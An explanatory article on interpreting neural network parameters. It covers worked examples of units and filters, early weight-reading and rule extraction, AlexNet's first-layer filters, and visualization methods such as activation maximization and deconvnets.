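# Interpreting the learned weights and biases of neural networks: what early deep learning understood and what it did not

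## What weights and biases are, and what understanding them would mean

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "leopard", by a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and the numbers it adds are its biases. Together they are called its parameters. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters by starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Deep learning is the practice of training networks with several layers, each working on the results of the one before. Anyone who has trained such a network can print out all of its parameters, but for most networks nobody can say what those parameters do. In the first years of deep learning, roughly 2009 to 2020, researchers made real progress on this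 problem for networks that classify images, but they learned much less about weights in general.

### Units, layers and training

The building block of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit takes a list of input numbers x, multiplies each one by its own weight, adds up the products, adds a bias b, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

y = max(0, w·x + b)

The expression w·x stands for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and so on. Researchers call a unit with this cut-off at zero a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without the cut-off or some other nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

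The bias sets how much evidence a unit needs before it responds. Michael Nielsen illustrates this in the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015) with a decision about whether to go to a cheese festival. Three inputs, each 1 for yes or 0 for no, represent whether the weather is good, whether a companion wants to come, and whether public transport is near. The weights are 6, 2 and 2, and the answer is yes whenever w·x + b is above zero. With a bias of −5, the answer is yes only when the weather is good, since 6 − 5 is positive and 2 + 2 − 5 is not. With a bias of −3, company and transport together are enough even in bad weather. Changing the bias alone changes the rule, so interpreting a unit's weights requires knowing its bias.

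A layer is a set of units that all take the same inputs, and their outputs become the inputs of the next layer. Nielsen's running example is a network for MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, whose values feed a middle layer of 30 units. These feed 10 output units, one per digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose unit has the largest output. Nielsen's units use a smooth S-shaped curve instead of the ReLU, which makes no difference here. The middle layer has 784 × 30 weights and 30 biases, or 23,550 parameters, and the output layer has another 310.

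Training begins with a measure of how wrong the network is, the cost. Nielsen uses

C = (1/2n) Σ ‖t − a‖²

where n is the number of training images, t is the list of ten outputs that the programmer wants for an image, and a is the list that the network gives. For each parameter, calculus supplies the slope ∂C/∂w: how fast the cost would rise if that one parameter went up a little and all the others stayed put. The program then moves every parameter a small step downhill,

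w → w − η ∂C/∂w

where η, the learning rate, is a number that the programmer picks. The program estimates the slopes from a small random batch of images (ten, in Nielsen's case), takes a step, draws another batch, and goes through the whole training set many times over. This is stochastic gradient descent. Nielsen's network classified 9,129 of the 10,000 test images correctly after one pass through the training images and 9,542 at its best. With a learning rate about thirty times higher, it never did better than guessing.

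A person wrote the program's 74 lines and chose the layer sizes, the batch size and the learning rate. Gradient descent produced the 23,860 parameters, and a second run from a different random start would produce different ones.

Parameters are easy to confuse with activations, which are the values that units output for one particular input. When the trained network receives a new digit, its 40 activations change but its parameters stay the same. The parameters determine how the network would respond to any image, including those nobody has tried.

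### Convolution, and the size of the problem

When a unit has its own weight for every pixel, training has to learn a vertical stroke on the left of an image separately from the same stroke on the right. A convolutional network avoids this by applying one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image and computing the unit formula each time. The outputs of one filter form a grid called a channel, which researchers usually treat as a single unit because the same weights and bias produced all of it. Reusing weights also greatly reduces the number of parameters. Nielsen counts 520 for a layer of twenty 5 × 5 filters, compared with 23,550 for the middle layer above.

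Take a 3 × 3 filter with a bias of −1 and these weights:

```
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
```

Suppose the filter is applied to a patch of an image in which pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. If the right-hand column of the patch is 1 and the rest is 0, the weighted sum is 3, and adding the bias of −1 gives an output of 2. On a patch of uniform brightness, the left and right columns cancel, so the sum is 0, the bias lowers it to −1, and the output is 0. The filter therefore responds where the image goes from dark on the left to bright on the right. The bias acts as a threshold. A faint edge, with a right-hand column of only 0.3, gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the output is again 0. With a bias of 0, the same weights would respond to every slight change of shading in that direction.

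Ten numbers and a line of arithmetic are enough to explain this filter, but real networks of the period were much larger. ImageNet is a database of more than 15 million labelled photographs, and from 2010 its organisers ran a yearly competition on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. AlexNet, the convolutional network that won in 2012, brought deep learning into the mainstream of image recognition. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that it had 60 million parameters and 650,000 neurons in eight layers, and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards. Their competition entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A single network did so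 for 18.2%. ReLUs, which cut training time to a sixth in a smaller test network, helped make training on this scale practical.

Weights are hard to interpret partly because there are so many of them, but probably more because the network has many layers. A single filter in AlexNet's third layer has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights, and each multiplies the output of another learned filter. Explaining what a weight of 0.04 does there requires knowing what that other filter responds to, which depends in turn on the filters feeding it. Only the first layer's filters avoid this problem, because they multiply pixels directly, and even they can be hard to interpret. Nielsen printed the twenty 5 × 5 filters of a digit-recognition network as shaded squares and could see patches of light and dark that chance would not produce, but found it difficult to tell what the filters were detecting.

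### Four things that "understanding" can mean

People who disagree about whether anyone understands neural networks often have different kinds of knowledge in mind. At least four are worth separating:

- the recipe, meaning the architecture (how many layers and units, connected how) and the training rule;
- the numbers, meaning the value of every weight and bias;
- the responses, meaning what property of the input makes each unit active;
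- the computation, meaning what the weights do with their inputs, step by step, to arrive at the output.

All four are easy to find for the edge filter, which also shows why responses differ from computation. Someone who only watched the filter run on photographs would report that it responds to vertical edges. The weights show that it outputs nothing for edges that go from bright to dark, and that it responds to two isolated white dots in the right-hand column, where there is no edge, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The computation covers every input, while a list of responses covers only the inputs somebody tried.

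Researchers in the first years of deep learning knew the full training procedure and the value of every weight and bias. They also knew some of what the units in image networks responded to, but they understood almost nothing about how the weights and biases computed a network's output.

Neuroscientists, who cannot record every neuron and connection in an animal, were among the first to remark on how odd it was to have full data on a network and still not know what understanding it would mean. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, pointed out that scientists already know all of an artificial network's connections, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and the entire training history. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) made much the same observation in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*.

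After showing that the digit network works, Nielsen asks what would happen if neural networks led to artificial intelligence within a few decades. The networks might be opaque, with "weights and biases we don't understand, because they've been learned automatically", and people would end up understanding neither the brain nor the machine. Nielsen also suggests how such networks might be understood. A network that detects faces might break the problem into smaller questions, such as whether there is an eye in the top left or a nose in the middle, and break those down further until single units could answer them from the pixels. But this is a guess. Nielsen gives a similar explanation of how a network recognizes digits, and admits that a trained network need not work that way.

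### Is a complete description an understanding?

In their 2019 essay *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about many kinds of object. The weights and the architecture together describe the network completely, since anyone who has both can run it on any image and get exactly the same answer. People can grasp the code, but they cannot reason from a list of millions of numbers, so a complete description may still not be an understanding. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, and that neuroscientists would do better to look for the rules of development and learning than to catalogue the tuning and wiring those rules produce.

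This means settling for the recipe in the list above. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, objects that the data, which are part of the recipe, are far from compact. For example, AlexNet's 1.2 million training images, at 256 × 256 pixels and three colour values per pixel, contain about 236 billion numbers, roughly 4,000 times the number of parameters that training produced from them, so the short program is short only if one leaves out the images. A defender could reply that a brief statistical summary of the images would do just as well, but Lindsay raises that possibility only as a question.

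Arguably, a more serious problem with the recipe is that it does not answer the questions people usually have about a particular network. The same 74 lines of code and the same images can produce one network that misclassifies a given 9 and another that classifies it correctly, and the code cannot explain the difference. According to Lindsay, the main thing anyone knew about good weights was that optimization could find them. That gap has not closed since. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats the theory of training and the study of mechanisms inside trained networks as work at different levels, and lists how and why those mechanisms form as a question that still needs much work.

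Some researchers thought this pessimism was excessive. In the 2016 talk *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Yarkoni called it a "mysterian" view and found it surprising and troubling. But Yarkoni was disputing the claim that scientists understand little about learned representations, the patterns of activations by which a layer encodes its input. That claim is about responses, where the evidence was always strongest. Saxe and colleagues instead questioned the label "black box" because, for some simplified networks, theorists can write exact formulas for how every weight changes during training. The formulas explain, for instance, why such networks learn broad distinctions (animal or plant) before fine ones (rose or daisy). But many of these results depend on removing the bend from the units, and without it a network computes only a weighted sum, however many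 layers it has. The results explain how training proceeds much better than they explain what a trained network like AlexNet does.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that earlier work has uncovered a good deal of structure in networks' representations, but that there has been "little progress" on understanding how parameters compute with them. They add that this makes it hard to predict how a network will perform on inputs unlike those researchers studied it on.

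The question also matters for safety because testers can run a system only on inputs that somebody thought to try, while its parameters determine what it does on all the others. An engineer who does not know what the parameters compute has to rely on such tests or on formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that the system meets an exact requirement for every input in a stated range.

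## Looking at the weights themselves

The most direct way to study a trained network is to print its weights and look for a pattern. Researchers were already doing this in the 1980s, when a network's weights could fit on a page, and they were able to explain one tiny network completely this way.

### Networks small enough to read

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the procedure that still supplies the slopes for gradient descent. One of their test problems was to decide whether a row of six inputs, each 0 or 1, is the same forwards and backwards. The network has two middle units and one output unit, which makes 14 weights and three biases. After training, the first middle unit had these weights on the six inputs:

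14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

The second middle unit had the same weights with the signs flipped, give or take 0.1.

Mirror positions have opposite weights, so a symmetrical row adds up to zero. Both middle units then stay off because their biases are negative, and the output unit comes on because its own bias is 6.4. The asymmetrical row 100000 gives the first middle unit a total of 14.2, which switches it on. That unit's weight of −8.8 then lowers the output unit's total to −2.4 and turns the output off. No asymmetrical row adds up to zero, because the three sizes of weight are roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Each of the eight possible left halves therefore has a different total, which only its mirror image on the right cancels. The second middle unit switches on for rows whose total is negative in the first. We can therefore see from the weights, without running the network, why it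 is right on all 64 possible inputs.

A few hundred weights are easier to read in a drawing than in a list. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) drew each weight as a rectangle, white if positive and black if negative, with an area that showed its size. Researchers now call this a Hinton diagram. The network had learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to switch on the output units for the right answers, here Margaret and Jennifer. Its 24 inputs for people fed one group of six units, and its 12 inputs for relationships fed another. Both groups fed into successive layers of 12, 6 and 24 units, for a total of 576 weights plus biases.

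The input does not encode nationality or generation, because it represents each person as one active unit out of 24. Yet the diagram of the six "person" units showed that one of them mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of the six encoded sex, probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt, for example, is always female. One of the six "relationship" units only predicted the sex of the answer. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another, although simple correlations between inputs and outputs would have given the wrong answers.

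Hinton also changed the training to make the weights easier to interpret. After every update, the program shrank each weight by 0.2%, a procedure known as weight decay, so that a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. Without decay, a large weight might be left over from the random start or an early stage of training. But decay also penalises the sum of the squared weights, and because (w/2)² + (w/2)² is half of w², training sometimes splits one feature between two nearly identical units. A reader of the diagram might then count that feature twice.

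The family-tree diagrams were readable because each rectangle showed a weight from a named input. The paper's two weight diagrams cover the connections from the people and from the relationships, which are 216 of the 576 weights. It has no diagram for the layers above, where each weight connects one unnamed unit to another.

The same condition held for the sonar networks that Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1988, which classified echoes as coming from a metal cylinder or a rock of similar shape. Each of the 60 inputs was the energy of the echo in one frequency band over a short period, and the largest network had 24 middle units and two outputs, or 1,488 weights. The networks classified up to 90.4% of unfamiliar echoes correctly. A simple method that copied the label of the most similar known echo got 82.7% right, and trained human listeners got between 88% and 97%. Because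 Gorman and Sejnowski knew what each input measured, they could identify features of the echo that the middle units picked out and match them to patterns in the weights from the inputs.

NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English, was about ten times larger. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) gave it a window of seven letters, with 29 input units for each, and trained it to output the sound of the middle letter. With 80 middle units it had 18,629 parameters, and it reached 95% on the 1,000 common words they trained it on. To understand it, they mostly looked at activations instead of weights. One middle unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once. When they averaged the activations for each of 79 letter-sound pairings and grouped the similar ones, the vowels separated completely from the consonants.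 A follow-up, *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, applied two statistical methods to the activations and found the same main division.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg then trained networks from three other random starts. The groupings came out much the same each time, but the weights were completely different. Renumbering a network's middle units rearranges its weights without changing what it computes, but this does not explain the result, because the two researchers could not find units in different networks that did the same job. A careful drawing of one network's weights therefore might not have applied to the next. They also added a random amount between -0.5 and 0.5 to every weight, when the average size of a weight was only 0.8, and performance barely changed, so the exact value of any one weight mattered little.

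### Turning weights into rules

Baron's survey from this period, *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, describes the early studies of internal representations as interesting but specific to the subjects they studied. Researchers therefore looked for something more general, such as the if-then rules of an expert system (a program that makes decisions from rules that a specialist could check). The method is to search, unit by unit, for the sets of inputs that push each unit past its bias.

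Take a unit with three inputs A, B and C, each 0 or 1, with weights 3, 2 and 2 and a bias of −3.5. No single input brings the total above zero, but any two do. A and B give 3 + 2 − 3.5 = 1.5, A and C give the same, and B and C give 0.5. The search returns three rules:

- if A and B, the unit is on;
- if A and C, the unit is on;
- if B and C, the unit is on.

It drops the set of all three because any pair is already enough. If the weight of C were −2 instead, A and B would still give 1.5, but an active C would lower that to −0.5. The only rule would then be "if A and B and not C".

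Three inputs give eight sets to try, counting the empty one, and each further input doubles the number. Twenty inputs give over a million sets, and the 2,304 weights of a filter in AlexNet's third layer give about 10^693. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, point out that every practical version of the search therefore takes shortcuts, such as limiting the number of conditions in a rule, and that the resulting rules match the network less exactly.

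Towell and Shavlik also noticed that a single simpler rule can often replace a long list of rules. The three rules above amount to "if at least two of A, B and C". Their method finds such rules by grouping weights of similar size and replacing each one with the group's average. In one of their examples, a unit has seven inputs, three with weights near 6.1 and four with weights near 1.1, and it turns on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 10.9. One large weight and all four small ones add up to only 10.5, while two large ones add up to 12.2. The small weights therefore never change the result, so the method deletes them, leaving the rule "if at least two of these three". A search through every possible set of the seven inputs would have covered 128 sets.

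In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik derived rules from networks that recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. They replaced a network of 3,000 connections with nine rules. They call the rules "somewhat murky", but a biologist could check them against known DNA patterns.

However, the rules describe an edited network, because the method averages the weights, deletes some and retrains the biases. The rules did slightly worse than the original network on the training examples and at least as well on new ones. They may suit someone who wants a good classifier, but they must disagree with the original network on some inputs.

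A more serious limit is that Towell and Shavlik built their networks from a biologist's rules. Each unit started with a name, such as "minus-35" for a region of the promoter, and the method assumes that the name still applies after training. They wrote that networks with random starting weights violate the method's assumptions. The method also treats every unit as fully on or fully off. That is a fair approximation for a unit with an S-shaped activation function and large weights, but a ReLU's output has no upper limit, so a weight of 1 on a very active input can outweigh a weight of 6 on a weakly active one.

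By 1995 there were enough such methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) to review them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. The methods differ in translucency, the term that the online notes *Understanding the data* use for how far a method looks at individual units rather than at the network as a whole. Some researchers did not examine the weights at all. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried a trained network and fitted a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to its outputs. This avoids searching through sets of weights, but the tree only approximates the network's outputs and does not show how the weights produce them.

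### AlexNet's first layer

The networks that revived the field after 2010 were far too large for rule extraction, but their first layers were easy to look at. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each with 363 weights, one for each of three colours at each pixel in an 11 × 11 patch. Because every weight belongs to one pixel and one colour, a program can rescale the weights to colour values and print each filter as a small picture. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton printed all 96 in their 2012 paper.

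Most of the pictures have an obvious structure. Some show a dark band next to a light one at a particular angle, and others show several parallel stripes, fine or coarse. The rest are mainly soft blobs of colour, often with one colour set against another. The network learned these patterns even though its training signal was only whether its guesses at labels such as "leopard" were right.

The filters also fell into two groups. AlexNet was too large for the memory of one graphics card, so its designers put 48 first-layer filters on each of two cards and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. The filters on one card were mostly colourless edges and stripes, while those on the other were mostly coloured. The designers attributed this division to the restricted connections between the cards. Unlike the single units of NETtalk, the two kinds of filter appeared in every run, whatever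 the random starting weights, although the cards sometimes swapped roles.

The striped filters resemble a function that engineers had long used to analyse texture, the Gabor filter. It is a wave that fades out with distance from its centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ)

Here u and v are the pixel coordinates x and y after a rotation by an angle θ, which sets the direction of the stripes. The wavelength λ sets their spacing, σ the size of the patch, γ how elongated it is, and φ whether a light stripe, a dark stripe or an edge sits in the middle. Where the fit is good, these five numbers, together with a position and an overall strength, can replace the 121 weights per colour. A person can reason about an angle and a spacing much more easily than about 121 separate numbers.

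The filters also resemble cells in the brain. From the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, and found many that fired for a bar or an edge at one angle in one small part of the visual field. Gabor functions describe many of these cells fairly well. This resemblance alone does not show that AlexNet sees as a cat does, or that what neuroscientists know about cortex explains the network.

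The likeness between first-layer filters and cells in the visual cortex is only weak evidence that later stages are alike. Part of it comes from the design. Convolutional networks descend from Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980, which he modelled on Hubel and Wiesel's findings, so small filters that each cover one patch of the image were planned from the beginning, though their preference for particular angles was not. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field also obtained very similar filters from a program that used no labels and only had to rebuild patches of natural photographs from as few active units as possible. Oriented edges are probably just an efficient way to describe photographs, and a brain and a network that both process such images could arrive at them for that reason alone. The likeness also doesn't explain how the network gets from edges to recognising a leopard, and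 the first layer holds only about 35,000 of AlexNet's 60 million parameters, or less than 0.06%.

### Why the pictures stop at the first layer

A picture of a first-layer filter's weights w also shows the image patch that excites the filter most, because among all patches x of the same strength ‖x‖, the weighted sum w·x is largest when x is a positive multiple of w. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus also used pictures of AlexNet's early layers to find faults in its filters, and they redesigned the network partly because of those faults.

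Viewing the weights as pictures no longer works in the second layer. Each of AlexNet's second-layer filters has 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 weights. A program can print them as 48 grey tiles, one for each first-layer filter on the same GPU, but the tiles don't look like pieces of a photograph. A bright square means that the unit responds more when the tile's first-layer filter, such as an edge filter, is active at that position. A person could use the first-layer pictures to interpret each tile, but would still have to combine 48 interpretations to understand the whole filter.

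Adding up the first-layer pictures, each multiplied by its second-layer weight, does not in general give a correct picture in pixels of what a second-layer unit responds to. It would if units only computed weighted sums, but they also cut off negative values at zero. Suppose the 3 × 3 edge filter from the first section has weights w and a bias of −1, and a second filter has weights −w and the same bias, so that it responds to edges that go from bright to dark. A second-layer unit that gives both filters a weight of 1 responds to a strong vertical edge in either direction, but adding the pictures gives w − w = 0, which is blank.

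More generally, write vⱼ for the second-layer weight on first-layer filter j. For a given image, the second-layer unit acts on the pixels with the combined weights

Σ vⱼwⱼ, summed only over the filters j that are active for that image.

A different image activates different filters, which changes the combined weights. The unit in effect has a separate set of pixel weights for each combination of active filters, so no single picture can represent it. AlexNet's filters also overlap in position, and the network keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood before the second layer, so the sum also depends on where in the image those largest activations occur.

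A Hinton diagram of third-layer weights can't be interpreted on its own, because the units those weights connect have no labels. Researchers who later traced weights between deeper layers first had to use other methods to work out what the units at both ends responded to.

### First layers that look like noise

Displaying the weights as an image can be useless even in the first layer, where every weight belongs to a pixel. In a fully connected network, each first-layer unit has its own weight for every pixel. Nielsen's digit network, for example, has 30 middle units, each with 784 weights that can be displayed as a 28 × 28 image. When such a network is trained without weight decay, these images typically look like television static, perhaps with a faint blotch near the centre. Yet Nielsen's network classified about 95% of the test digits correctly.

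Some of the static is random. The slope for a first-layer weight is a sum over training images, and each term has the value of the weight's pixel as a factor. In the MNIST training set, 67 of the 784 pixels, mostly in the corners, are black in all 60,000 images. Their value is always zero, so the slopes for their weights are also zero, and those weights keep their random starting values. In a network with 30 middle units, there are 2,010 such weights.

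The same argument explains much of the rest. Every update to a unit's weights is a combination of training images, so gradient descent can only add patterns that such combinations contain. Pen strokes are several pixels wide, and neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. If the random start includes a fine checkerboard of positive and negative weights, the strokes cover both kinds of square about equally. The checkerboard then hardly affects the weighted sum, so training does little to remove it. Weight decay would shrink it, so adding weight decay to the training rule can make the same network's weights look tidier even if it classifies digits no better.

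A fully connected network also has no information about which pixels are neighbours. If a programmer shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the network would learn the task equally well, but its weights would look like static when displayed in the shuffled order. A lack of visible structure is therefore not evidence that a network has learned nothing. A convolutional network would do worse on the shuffled images because its small filters rely on nearby pixels belonging together. The readable edges in AlexNet's first layer therefore come partly from the architecture and partly from the photographs.

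The untouched corner weights have no effect on the network's output for any training image, and almost none for the test images, which come from the same collection. But if someone wrote a digit in the corner of the frame, each middle unit would multiply those pixel values by weights still at their random starting values.

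## Pictures of what excites units in deeper layers

Drawing a deep unit's weights doesn't produce a meaningful picture, so researchers looked for images that strongly activate the unit. The simplest way is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) describes two problems with this method. Somebody has to decide how many photographs to keep and what they have in common, and the unit often responds to only part of each photograph. If the nine photographs that activate a unit most all show dogs on lawns, the unit might be responding to dogs, fur or grass.

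Two methods were meant to be more precise. Activation maximization builds an image from scratch, and the deconvolutional network traces an activation in a real photograph back to the pixels that caused it.

### Building an image by gradient ascent

Training changes the weights and leaves the images alone. Activation maximization does the opposite. Write h(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on an image x, with all weights and biases fixed. The method looks for

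x* = arg max h(x), among images with ‖x‖ = ρ

where ‖x‖ is the overall strength of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) and ρ is a fixed number. Without that limit, the program could usually raise the activation for ever just by making the image stronger. It starts from random pixels, computes how fast the activation would rise with each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step uphill:

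x ← x + η ∂h/∂x

It then rescales the image to strength ρ and repeats until the activation stops growing. For a first-layer unit, the result is a picture of the unit's weights.

For deeper units, the search takes account of the cut-offs at zero that make it misleading to add up filter pictures. Recall the second-layer unit that responds to a strong vertical edge in either direction, for which the sum of the pictures was blank. At one position its activation is

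h(x) = max(0, w·x − 1) + max(0, −w·x − 1)

If the random starting image has w·x = 1.5, only the first term is active, so the slope is w and the search strengthens the dark-to-bright edge. If the image has w·x = −1.5, the search produces the opposite edge. Each of these runs correctly finds one of the two edges that excite the unit, but misses the other. If w·x starts between −1 and 1, both terms are zero and so is the slope, so the search leaves the image unchanged.

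Erhan and colleagues expected different starting points to lead to different patterns. They tested the method on networks with three hidden layers, trained without labels on either 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits or 100,000 small patches of natural photographs. They ran the search from nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. Each pattern also excited its own unit much more than it excited others. This suggested that a single picture might describe a unit well, at least in small networks.

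The best-known unit of the period came from a far larger network, described in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011). The network had a billion parameters and was trained without labels on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, which took 1,000 machines three days. It learned to reconstruct its input from its activations, with a penalty that favoured having few groups of units active at once. The researchers then looked for the unit whose activation best separated faces from other things. That unit classified 81.7% of 37,000 test images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Another unit reached about 75% for cat faces in a similar test with the same baseline. Gradient ascent on these two units produced a blurry human face and a blurry cat.

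Le and colleagues chose each unit using the same images on which they reported its score, which inflates the result. But the best units of the untrained network, chosen in the same way, scored only 67.0% for faces and 66.0% for cats, so training made a real difference. When they removed every training image in which a face-finding program detected a face, the best score for faces fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best simple linear filter. The "cat unit" was still wrong about a quarter of the time, which no one could tell from the picture of a cat.

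With labelled classes the method is easier to apply, because the researcher already knows which output unit stands for "goose". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a network similar to AlexNet and maximized

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the score for class c on image I, and λ sets the penalty for strong images. They used the score instead of the final probability, because the search can raise the probability of one class simply by lowering the scores of the others. The images have recognisable fragments of the class, often with several aspects of its appearance jumbled together in one frame.

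### Why the search needs constraints

If the only constraint is a limit on the strength of the image, gradient ascent on a large network mostly produces noise. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, described the results as a collection of "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns, and copies of a common motif with no overall arrangement. These images can excite a unit more than any photograph does. They are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network get them wrong.

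Nobody fully understands where the fine patterns come from, but there are two explanations, which could both be true. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively attributed the patterns to the weights. In networks like AlexNet, the five first-layer edge filters with the coarsest stripes had an average activation of 90, and the five with the finest had an average of 5.4. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds probably needs larger weights on the fine filters to give them any influence. When the program works backwards to find the slope for each pixel, it multiplies by those same weights, so each step adds too much fine detail. Chris Olah and colleagues, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), pointed to layers that skip positions or keep only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, which create checkerboard patterns in the slopes.

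The remedy is regularization, which means pushing the search towards images that look more natural. Yosinski and colleagues did this by adding an operation r to every step,

x ← r(x + η ∂h/∂x)

and tried four versions of r:

- shrink all pixel values a little, so that a few extreme pixels cannot dominate;
- blur the image, which removes fine patterns;
- set the weakest pixels to zero, so that the background stays blank;
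- set to zero the pixels that contribute least to the activation, estimated by multiplying each pixel's value by its slope.

They then tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the images, and kept four combinations whose styles complemented each other. With these they could nearly always guess the class of an output unit from its pictures.

*Feature Visualization* describes another remedy, shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly at random before each step. This steers the search away from patterns that excite the unit only when every pixel is exactly in place. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Anh Nguyen and colleagues went further and used a second network, trained to generate images, to produce the candidate images, which look almost like photographs.

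Stronger regularization makes it harder to tell whether the content of a picture comes from the unit or from the regularizer. A generator that has learned what dogs look like may add a body to the picture for a unit that responds only to a muzzle. Weaker regularization adds less content but leaves more noise. Researchers also chose regularizers by looking at the resulting pictures, so they were partly selecting for pictures that people recognise. If a unit responds to something with no human name, its picture might look like a familiar object or like the result of a failed search.

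Even so, the improved pictures revealed a progression that nobody had programmed in GoogLeNet, a 2014 image network also called Inception V1. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post announcing the longer article, describes it as running from edges to textures, then to patterns, then to parts of objects. Yosinski and colleagues also found a channel in the fifth layer of an AlexNet-like network that responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes is "face". They checked this by moving in front of a webcam and watching the channel's activations follow their faces across the frame.

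Other units did not fit a single description. One fifth-layer channel responded most strongly to dog faces, but it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. The nine photographs that excited it most contained no flowers, while the optimized pictures partly revealed them, which is an advantage of optimization over example photographs. To find such mixtures more reliably, Olah and colleagues optimized several images at once for the same unit and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For one GoogLeNet unit, this produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

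Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic. A single picture of what excites such a unit can mislead even if it is accurate, because it may leave out the feature that matters for a particular input. Polysemantic units cast doubt on studying units one at a time, as did Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random directions in a layer seemed just as meaningful as its units.

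### Tracing one activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, started from real photographs instead. They ran a photograph through the network, picked one activation in one layer, and set all the others in that layer to zero. They then used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to undo the network's operations one layer at a time, from that activation down to the pixels, with up to three steps per layer. The deconvnet uses the weights of the network under study and learns none of its own.

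The first step, unpooling, reverses max-pooling, in which a convolutional network keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. If a neighbourhood has the activations 0, 3, 1 and 2, the network passes on the 3, and the program records its position, the second, as a "switch". To unpool, the program puts the value back in the second position and fills the other three with zeros.

Next, rectification sets any negative values to zero, as the ReLU does on the way up.

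The last step is filtering with transposed weights. In the forward pass, a filter turns a patch into one number. To project back down, the program multiplies the filter's weights by that number and adds the resulting patch to the layer below. For the 3 × 3 edge filter from the first section, an activation of 2 becomes three rows of −2, 0, 2, which is a dark stripe beside a bright one. Where patches from several filters overlap, the program adds their values.

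Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest activations of each unit and set the results beside the original photographs. The comparison could be informative. In one case, the nine photographs seemed to have nothing in common until the reconstructions showed only the grass in their backgrounds. For a random selection of units in a network based on AlexNet, they found:

- in layer 2, corners and other combinations of edges and colours;
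- in layer 3, textures such as meshes, and printed text;
- in layer 4, parts typical of certain classes, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs;
- in layer 5, whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

They also watched these features form during training and found that the lower layers settled after a few passes through the images, while the upper ones took 40 to 50. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, higher layers generally gave better results, which fits the idea that features become more useful with depth.

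The random selection covered many units, so this sequence is unlikely to be a few lucky finds. Zeiler and Fergus also checked some pictures without relying on the deconvnet. They slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the activation of the strongest layer-5 channel for each position of the square. The activation fell sharply when the square covered the region that the deconvnet had picked out. But the region that most strongly activates a channel is not always the one that most affects the classifier's answer. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to lettering, while the classifier's answer depended most on a wheel.

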